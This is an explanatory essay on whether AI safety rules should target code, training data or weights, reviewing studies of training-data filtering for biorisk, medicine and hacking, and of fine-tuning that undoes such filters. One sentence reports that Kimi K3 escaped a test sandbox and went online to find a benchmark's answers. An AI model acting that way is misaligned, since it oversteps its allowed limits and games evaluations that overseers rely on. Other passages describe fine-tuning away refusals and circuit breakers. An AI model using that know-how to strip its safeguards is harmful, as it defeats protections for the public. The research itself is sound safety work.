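# Code, data or weights: which part of an AI system should safety rules control?

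## What are the code, the data and the weights, and what can someone do with each alone?

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers that a machine set by repeated correction, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. Developers start with code and data, and a long computation called a training run uses them to produce a file of these numbers, called the weights. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, the think tank Open Future describes a consensus that the parts of an AI system are the training data, the code for training and running the system, and the model's parameters, which for most purposes means the weights.

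There is no consensus about which part safety rules should control. Some biosecurity researchers want to keep certain biological data out of training. Others worry more about weights, which a company can publish and a thief can copy. Others think the unpublished methods inside AI companies matter most, since a rival who learns them can build its own model. All of these are artifacts, meaning anything a developer produces or holds in making a model, whether code, data, weights or recorded know-how. How much a rule about one artifact can achieve depends on what a person can do with that artifact alone, which in turn depends on how the parts fit together.

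### How developers make a model

Architecture code is the program that defines a model's structure and how it computes, including how many layers of calculation it has and how each layer passes its results to the next. The code contains no knowledge of subjects such as French or chemistry. Before training, the model's weights are random numbers, so its output is gibberish.

During training, software first splits the data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training code then gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials. Much of what the model learns is stored in the settings of those dials, which nobody sets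 by hand.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the whole sequence. In it, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six language models and publishes nearly everything that went into them. The largest has about 379 billion parameters. Its pre-training, the stage that supplies most of the knowledge and uses most of the computing, covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, meaning that software (usually another language model) generated them. The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while increasing the length of text it could take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

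The team then began post-training, which improves a model at particular kinds of work. They used reinforcement learning to train five versions, each specialized in an area such as search or scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training code adjusts the weights to favor what succeeded. Merging the five sets of weights into one model took a few minutes. The last step was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, at a small part of the original cost. The team used 330 billion tokens of demonstrations for this, about 2% of the amount used in pre-training.

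Another way to shape a model is distillation, which means training it on a different model's outputs. This copies some of the other model's abilities without requiring its weights. Companies also distill their own models, though most discussion of distillation is about competitors doing it to each other. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained nine specialized "teacher" models and distilled them into one.

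In the last step, deployment, the developer copies the weights onto specialized chips and runs them with the architecture code to generate text in response to a user's input. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access, so customers receive outputs but not the weights.

All of this takes arithmetic, and lawmakers like to count it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

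C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. For Olmo 3 7B, a small model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 2.5 × 10²³ operations. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the figure as 2.6 × 10²³, so the rule does quite well.

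### Architecture code and training know-how

Architecture code and training know-how both concern how to build a model, but they differ greatly in how many people have them.

Architecture code is short and often public. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) presents a free teaching package. Students can use it to trace the structure of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and researchers can replace the attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) by changing one line. Competitors also build on each other's code. Moonshot AI credits code from DeepSeek, a rival Chinese lab, in the header of *modeling_kimi_k25.py*, the architecture code for one of Moonshot's earlier models.

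Training know-how is what a team has learned about making the run succeed, including which data to mix and in what proportions, how fast to adjust the weights, and what to do when things go wrong. Some of it is in training code and settings, and some is only in people's heads. The research organization RAND calls such techniques and design know-how algorithmic insights. *K2-Horizon* contains many small examples. The team's usual recipe for mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, and the team fixed this by alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. A model specialized in coding turned out better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. Nobody could have learned either fact from the architecture code. The team also says that other open releases disclose their pipelines for producing training data less often than any other part.

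Experience seems to matter most in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that theory offers less guidance there, especially for reinforcement learning, so its developers had to run several experiments for each model to find good settings. Improvements in AI capabilities also come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes an international assessment by scientists.

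### The sizes of the parts

Kimi K3, for example, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, in this case 16 of 896. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 104 billion active parameters, and the compute formula should use the active count for a model of this type.

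Moonshot stores the weights in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per number, so 2.8 trillion numbers would take up 1.4 terabytes. The posted files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), presumably because the format also needs scaling factors and some parts of the model use more precise numbers. They fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. The configuration file that sets the model's dimensions takes up about 7 kilobytes.

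The size of a weight file is a poor measure of how many parameters a model has, because it also depends on how many bytes store each one. The largest K2-Horizon model has about a seventh of K3's parameters, but its developers published it at two bytes per parameter, so its file is 758 gigabytes, about half the size of K3's. The training data for the K2-Horizon family takes up far more room, 21.6 terabytes, even in the compressed form the team released.

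### Four people, one artifact each

Suppose four people each have one thing from a model like Kimi K3. One has the architecture code, another the dataset, another the weights, and the last an unpublished training method. All of them want a working model as good as the original.

Someone with only the architecture code can study the model's design and build a small working version. An outside programmer has done roughly this with *Kimi K3*, an implementation written from scratch using the published technical report. The same code defines the full 2.8-trillion-parameter structure and runs a 20-million-parameter version on a laptop, but the project does not cover training at full scale. Producing useful weights for the full model would take the data, expertise and computing power, which account for nearly all of the model's cost.

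The person with the dataset can read it, search it, remove things from it or pass it on. They can also train a model on it, since usable code is free, and the model's quality depends mainly on how much they can spend. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model that its developers trained on consumer graphics cards for about $5,090. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, which *Olmo 3* prices at $2.75 million. K3 would cost a good deal more. Its predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and if K3 was trained on the same number, the formula gives about 10²⁵ operations, nearly 40 times the figure for the small Olmo model. Someone whose dataset is small and specialized can avoid paying for pre-training by downloading another developer's weights and fine-tuning them on it, which produces a general model with some extra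 knowledge.

Of the four, only the weights give someone a full-strength model without any training. To run it, they need the architecture code, which for K3 comes with the download, and enough hardware. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialized AI chips) working together, but a holder can rent chips by the hour. They can also shrink the model, as in *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which uses about two and a half bits per weight. They can fine-tune the model, or use its outputs to train a smaller one by distillation. Without the data and the training code, though, they can't see what went into the model or repeat the training run with one part of it changed, and they have only indirect ways of finding out what the model learned.

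Someone who has only the training method, perhaps as a page of notes or a memory, has nothing to run. They still need data, code and computing to get a model, and the method only reduces the amount of computing. Attention Residuals, a technique that lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, shows how much a secret method could save, although Moonshot published this one. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that in the company's experiments, a model with the technique matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute. On a run of 10²⁵ operations, that would save 2 × 10²⁴, which is worth a lot of money to a company about to start such a run but doesn't help someone who only has a laptop.

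Improvements in methods can also combine to make training more efficient. Moonshot AI reports that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so the same result would take about 40% of the computing. The company credits a new architecture and better training and data recipes, but doesn't say how much each contributed. A competitor who copies the published architecture therefore can't tell how much of the gain it will get.

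So the value of a method depends heavily on who gets it, and the value of a large dataset does too, though less so. Weights, by contrast, are worth most to people who could never have trained the model themselves.

### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or code. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe openness as a gradient, from models only the developer can use to models the public can download on various terms. They note that few developers also share their training data and code.

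An AI system must meet a higher standard to count as "open source". In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the data. The code must include whatever filtered and processed the data, and the information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission.

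The definition does not require developers to release all of their training data, which was the most contested point in drafting it. Some participants argued that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without the complete training set. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records. Developers must share what they legally can, say where others can find or buy the rest, and describe in detail whatever has to stay private, so that a hospital, for example, could assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. The volunteers who worked on the definition also concluded that someone modifying a system needs the code for training and data processing more than the data. In their trial reviews, Pythia, OLMo and T5 met the definition, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's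 Mixtral did not.

Kimi K3 is open-weight but not open-source. Moonshot AI's license lets people run, modify and fine-tune the model, but a business that sells access to it needs a separate agreement once the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. That conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. Willison credits the company with consistently saying "open weight" in its own materials. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report and parts of the infrastructure code among the published materials, but no training data. K2-Horizon's developers released the pre-training data itself, which is more than the definition requires.

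*The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) argues that weights alone do not give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify AI systems. This seems right for auditing a model, but it is too strong for using and modifying one, since someone with K3's weights can do both on the first day. The distinction between open-weight and open-source matters much more to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does than to someone who wants to misuse it.

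### Five tests for an object of control

A dangerous artifact is a good thing to regulate only if a rule can work on it, and five tests help to judge whether one could. Their results can't simply be added up, because even perfect security accomplishes very little if anyone can replace the thing being secured.

1. Necessity. Does the harm require this kind of artifact? If people can cause the harm just as easily without it, controlling it prevents nothing. The answer can change with the harm in question, so "necessary" always means necessary for something in particular.

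2. Substitution. If someone cannot get this particular artifact, will another do the same job, and at what extra cost? The United States moved cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter in 2006 because people made methamphetamine from them, and large producers later switched to a different starting chemical. A substitute that costs ten times as much may still leave the rule worth having.

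3. Containment. Can the people who hold the artifact keep it from everyone else for as long as the rule needs? This depends on how easily somebody can copy it, how many people have to handle it in their daily work, and whether anyone would notice a theft.

4. Recall. Once the artifact has escaped, can anyone get it back or make it useless? Some things are easy to guard and impossible to retrieve. For those, a rule has to act before the first release, and a mistake is permanent.

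5. Harmless use. Can a rule restrict the artifact without stopping the harmless things that people do with it? The pseudoephedrine rule put a small burden on everyone with a cold. The cost is lowest where the dangerous portion is small and regulators can separate it from the rest, or where they can give legitimate users access without giving it to everybody.

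## Does removing dangerous text from the training data keep a language model from learning it?

Nobody can recall a model's weights after strangers have downloaded them, so a safeguard that works before the weights exist is attractive. One such safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Most other safeguards come later, such as training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their own company, OpenAI. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities.

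Filtering can work only if dangerous knowledge comes from a fairly small and recognizable part of the data, and if the model can't learn it from the rest. Experiments with small models suggest this is mostly true of specialized biology facts, but it looks much less true of hacking. In either subject, filtering the training data doesn't control what text the model receives after training.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

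The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch with the same design and settings, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They released the study in August 2025 and later revised it for a conference.

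The researchers did not want to handle real instructions for biological weapons, so they used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. It is a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that an attacker would need to know but that is harmless by itself. They aimed to remove text that teaches the answers.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages, starting with a keyword search. A language model listed about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted papers, and software searched for them in more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work for general readers. About 91% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then scored the rest, so that harmless text mentioning pathogens, such as advice about covering your cough, could stay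 in. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher-quality, more specialized text. The "strong" filter used only the keyword search and removed every document it caught. The "weak" filter did the same for the main data, but in the final portion it removed a caught document only if the classifier also flagged it.

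| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main data | none | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, final portion | none | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Biorisk questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biorisk questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives about 25% on either biology test, so the filtered models did no better than chance, or hardly better, when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That is plausible, since always picking the longest answer on the original test scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped questions that other models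 could answer from the options alone, but some clues may well have remained.

The filter reduced the model's general knowledge very little. With the weak filter, it rose slightly, perhaps because the team replaced the discarded documents with other scientific text. This is a little surprising because the filter was crude. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier catches 98% of the unwanted text, only 44% of what it flags is unwanted. So a developer can discard a lot of harmless biology text by mistake without hurting the model much elsewhere, though a biologist might notice the difference before it showed up in these tests.

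The team trained the unfiltered model only until it got about half of the original questions right, using about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the estimate for Kimi K3. The experiment shows that a filter can remove a small model's modest knowledge of a subject, but not whether it can do the same to a large model that knows much more about neighboring subjects.

### How much fine-tuning undoes the filter?

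Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone who holds the weights tries to remove it. To measure it, the researchers fine-tuned their own models on 300 million tokens of scientific papers from the same collection that experts had drawn the test questions from. The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 updates to their weights they still scored below the unfiltered model.

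O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attack on circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple choice. A small amount of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the safeguard, so a user could remove it by accident, but the same text had no effect on the filtered models. Safeguards in earlier studies had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen. The researchers therefore describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the alternatives.

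Even after a tenfold increase, the attack was small. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what the model had read in training, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They see finding suitable data as the bigger obstacle. WMDP cost over $200,000 to create, and they expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble because it would take real expertise. Fine-tuning on the documents that the classifier had scored as most dangerous restored less of the knowledge than fine-tuning on the expert-chosen papers.

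EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, not robust to it. It doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little data. If that's right, filtering is more useful when the removed material is also hard to find elsewhere, and removing material that anyone can download mostly just makes extra work for an attacker.

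The team also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Information that arrives after training

Filtering does badly on the test of substitution because a passage in the prompt can replace the missing training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from summaries of biology papers and asked each one twice, with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the summary, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

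Circuit breaking helped. Filtered models that had also gone through it failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the summary, every combination of defenses failed.

How much this matters depends on who finds the passage. The experiment supplied exactly the right text, with nothing misleading around it. A real attacker would have to locate that text, and some of the most dangerous details may not be in any public document. But models now carry out long tasks on their own, including the searching. This weakens the argument, reasonable in 2025, that a model adds little because a person who already has the right paper can simply read it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a contained test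 environment, and went online to find a benchmark's answers. A model that can search like this can make up for many gaps in its training.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

Two companies published findings in the same month as EleutherAI. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used classifiers to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Filtering cut the model's margin over chance on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, with no clear loss on useful tasks. EleutherAI's multiple-choice scores also fell, by somewhat more.

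OpenAI's finding was less favorable to filtering. The company filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. It did not cut those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model that does about equally well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing requests and expected gpt-oss to do worse than o4-mini in biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

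These results conflict less than they seem to. Halving a dataset still leaves most of its facts in the training data if several documents repeat each fact, and a model may still learn a fact that appears five times instead of ten. The comparison was also much less controlled than EleutherAI's, because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. So OpenAI's result is decent evidence that removing some of the text on a subject doesn't work, but weak evidence about removing all of it.

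Model size could also be part of the explanation. The gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. If so, the few documents a filter misses would matter more as models grow, and filtering would work worst on the largest models, which people worry about most. Because halving the biology data made so little difference, Wallace and colleagues drew the mildly reassuring conclusion that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training the model on more of it.

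### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on English web pages, but the model still learned a little French because some of those pages contained French quotations. A document filter must either leave such fragments in or discard a lot of English with them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier used context to mark medical words and phrases, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They then either skipped the weight adjustments for the marked tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. Replacing the tokens removed more medical knowledge.

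The tested models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no measurable loss outside biology and medicine. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as "bone cysts are a type of bacteria."

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. For the largest model, it was less than a seven-thousandth of the computing that the filtered model had used. For a filter on whole documents, it was about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, which is the best available reply to the worry that filtering works less well on larger models. But the trend would have to continue much further to hold for Kimi K3, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest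 model in the experiment.

Their fine-tuning results are more mixed. The researchers compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking, although the tests differ in several ways. Filtering may leave a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to the computing spent on pre-training, to recover what they had missed.

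An older concern, supported by some studies of toxic language, was that a model has to know about a danger in order to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more questions on other subjects. They think it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with a document filter declined harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

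### Putting the knowledge where the developer can delete it

All filters depend on labels, and at this scale labels are never perfect. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, tried a method that tolerates labeling mistakes better. They reserved a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject, biology. Training on text labeled as biology changed only those weights. For some of the text labeled as harmless, the model trained with the reserved weights switched off. Text without a clear label could change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

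The advantage is that once the reserved part has begun to specialize in biology, a biology article that the labels missed still mostly changes the weights there. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled. Their method removed Spanish better than filtering did at every error rate above zero.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model kept more of its other knowledge, including chemistry and medicine, than filtered models that had lost a comparable amount of biology. The method needed about 6% more computing. However, it resisted fine-tuning no better than a good filter. Knowledge of biology returned to the unfiltered level after 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with a strict filter that also removed neighboring subjects. It returned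 after 85 million tokens with a filter that removed only biology, and after 13 million with RMU.

A removable part might save a developer from paying for the second training run normally needed to release a filtered model openly and keep a full version for trusted customers. The developer could in principle train once and delete the part only from the copy it publishes. The leak of biology into the rest of the model also shrank as the models in these experiments got larger, but all of them were tiny, with 8 million to 64 million parameters.

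### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced that it had filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model about 400 times the size of EleutherAI's. The company wanted the model to be good at coding without making powerful hacking tools freely available. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills.

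Moonshot AI also trained a similar version without these cuts. On an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. The original K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin. Without the filter, further training raised the score by about 57 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. Moonshot AI's stated goal was to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, and filtering kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Filtering doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary coding much, since K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. But the filtered model is more than twice as good at this kind of hacking as the model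 it replaces, which matters to anyone worried about what criminals can download.

This was also a harder test of filtering than the experiments with small models, because the filter came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it started from weights that had already been through K3's pre-training, apparently with the hacking material still in the data. Filtering the later stages can avoid strengthening a skill, but it is too late to keep the model from learning the basics.

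Moonshot AI promised to publish the full weights by November 4. Until then, nobody outside the company could fine-tune the model to see how quickly the missing skill returned. No outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to have appeared since the company announced its scores. Government testers in Britain and the United States assessed the original K3 and published their results in July as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. K3 predates the filter, so its score is useful only as a starting point for comparison.

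Even so, Moonshot AI has told outsiders more than most developers have. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that several developers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, how much they had removed or what difference it made. A law that required filtering would also have to make developers disclose at least these facts, because an inspector can't get them from the weights alone.

### Can a capable model work out what is missing?

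A good chemist who has never read about explosives could probably still work out which kinds of compounds release a lot of energy quickly. Critics of filtering expect that a capable model could likewise reason its way from ordinary chemistry and biology to dangerous conclusions. The developer can't remove that basic knowledge or the ability to reason without ruining the model for legitimate users. Since models reason better with each generation, a filter that works today would slowly stop working even if nobody tampered with the weights.

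Defenders of data filtering can argue that much dangerous knowledge comes from experiments. Reasoning alone can't establish how a particular organism behaves under particular conditions, because living things could have turned out differently. A model trained without the result may be able to list the possibilities, but a novice who relies on it still needs a laboratory and time to find out which one is right. In 2025 defenders could also argue that language models were poor at inventing anything, but that argument is weaker now.

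Filtering out toxic language has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because rudeness takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text, but detailed scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents makes a real difference.

But their experiment can't settle the argument about reasoning, because the models were small, had no training in following instructions, and answered single questions. The scores measure what a model remembers and give little evidence of what a much stronger model could derive in a week.

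Filtering probably works worst against hacking. A program with a flaw is still an ordinary program, so understanding code well already helps a model find the flaw. A model can also run its attempt and see at once whether it worked, which it can't do with a virus. K3.1 Pro fits this account, since its hacking score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% while its developer was removing hacking material from the new training. But the result fits equally well if K3 had learned the relevant knowledge in pre-training and more coding practice made it usable. Separating the two explanations would take a very expensive experiment, in which someone pre-trains a large model without the hacking material and then gives it the same post-training. If the model still reached about 80%, the critics would be right about hacking, and there would be little reason to keep filtering for it.

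By autumn 2026, O'Brien had come to worry that *Deep Ignorance* had presented his results too optimistically and that companies were treating filtering as a solid solution. He thought the paper should have stressed that filtering is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the information in the prompt. The team had measured and reported both weaknesses, but he had underestimated their importance. In the summer of 2025 he was thinking of chatbots, and assumed that a model with a search tool would add little for someone who could search without it. A year later he was running many AI agents day and night on his own experiments and getting enormous help from them, although he already knew how to code.

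He now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then stop working as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that survive fine-tuning and stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when it is given the material. Nobody has such a method yet, and he thinks finding one is a scientific problem that more of the known techniques won't solve.

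Some other researchers have grown more optimistic about filtering over the same period, and at least one doubts that many companies rely on it in the way O'Brien fears. The disagreement is partly about whom a filter has to stop. O'Brien's pessimism seems right for a skilled team with money and access to the scientific literature, but a filter that uses under 1% of the training budget still seems worthwhile against someone with little expertise and no special data.

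Filtering the training data may also be more worthwhile for companies that keep their weights private, since they control the fine-tuning and can monitor what goes into the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that such a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and then connect it to a restricted database for users it has vetted. A vaccine researcher would get an expert assistant, and everyone else would use the same weights without the database.

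## Should some biological data be kept out of AI training?

The case for restricting data is stronger for biological AI models, which developers train on data such as DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models depend on specialized datasets, some of which took laboratories decades and a great deal of money to produce, whereas a chatbot can learn the same fact from thousands of web pages.

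The usual example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that training it cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The code isn't much of an obstacle either. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. The data was far more expensive, because AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that cost about $12 billion in total to work out by experiment.

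More computing power can't easily replace the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that a program can get better at chess or Go without outside data because the rules are fully known. Nobody knows all the rules that connect a genome to what an organism does, so a model has to learn them from measurements.

It matters a lot which data are kept out. Sequence data record the order of the letters in DNA or of the building blocks in a protein, and most of them are public. Functional data record what a sequence does, such as whether a change to a virus makes it spread more easily, and researchers have to collect them in a laboratory. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes the need for functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

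Some people fear that a model good enough to help design vaccines could also help someone design a worse virus. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that AI tools could already design simple toxins, though they expected any threat from these to stay local. They found that the tools might be able to predict some narrow features related to how severe a disease is. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the Academies knew of no dataset that could train one to do it. Anyone with a design would still have to make the toxin or virus, and AI does not necessarily make that easier.

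### What developers have left out

The developers of two biological models voluntarily left some viral data out of training. For the open version of ESM3, a protein model, they removed sequences found only in viruses, as well as everything from the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, removed viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) but kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

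Both models did badly on the biology left out of their training data. ESM3's open version became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse on other proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's predictions for human viruses with laboratory results and found an average correlation of 0.034, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking.

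Nobody outside the project can say how well Evo 2 would have done with the viruses left in. Measuring the effect of an omission properly requires training the same model with and without the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for ESM-2, an older protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Their widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, just under 5% of the entries.

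The filter made almost no difference for non-viral proteins. For viral ones, the loss grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with medical text. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models gained only 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as unfiltered ones did, compared with 99% as much for non-viral proteins.

The loss varied a lot between virus families, though. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models performed best on. In the mutation test, it was the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss. This makes sense, because a filter can only remove what the model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 is not very good at viruses even without filtering. Filtering would probably cause a larger loss in a better model.

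Some evidence, however, suggests that a model can do well on virus tasks without training on viruses. *ViroBench* (2026) compares DNA models on sorting viruses into groups and identifying their hosts. Models trained on a wide range of viruses usually did better than much larger ones that weren't. But one model with no viruses in its training data remained highly competitive, and the largest version of Evo 2 matched or beat some models built for viruses. This may be because animal genomes contain remnants of old viruses, so traces remain even after a developer removes the viruses themselves. But sorting viruses is a fairly easy test. An ordinary search for similar sequences, which doesn't model how a virus behaves, also did well on parts of it.

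### Putting the data back

Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are open-weight models, so anyone can fine-tune them on the data their developers removed. Four teams have tried this or something close to it, all with public sequences.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral sequences, which raised its correlation with the laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. They also found signs that the original Evo 2 had learned something relevant from the data its developers left in. They describe the recovered ability as modest and not readily usable for harm.

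Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on a much smaller set, the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. On this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model scored about 0.5 and the fine-tuned one 0.59. An existing specialized tool scored 0.8, so the experiment gave nobody an ability that wasn't already available, but it did show that a small amount of data can restore some of the missing ability.

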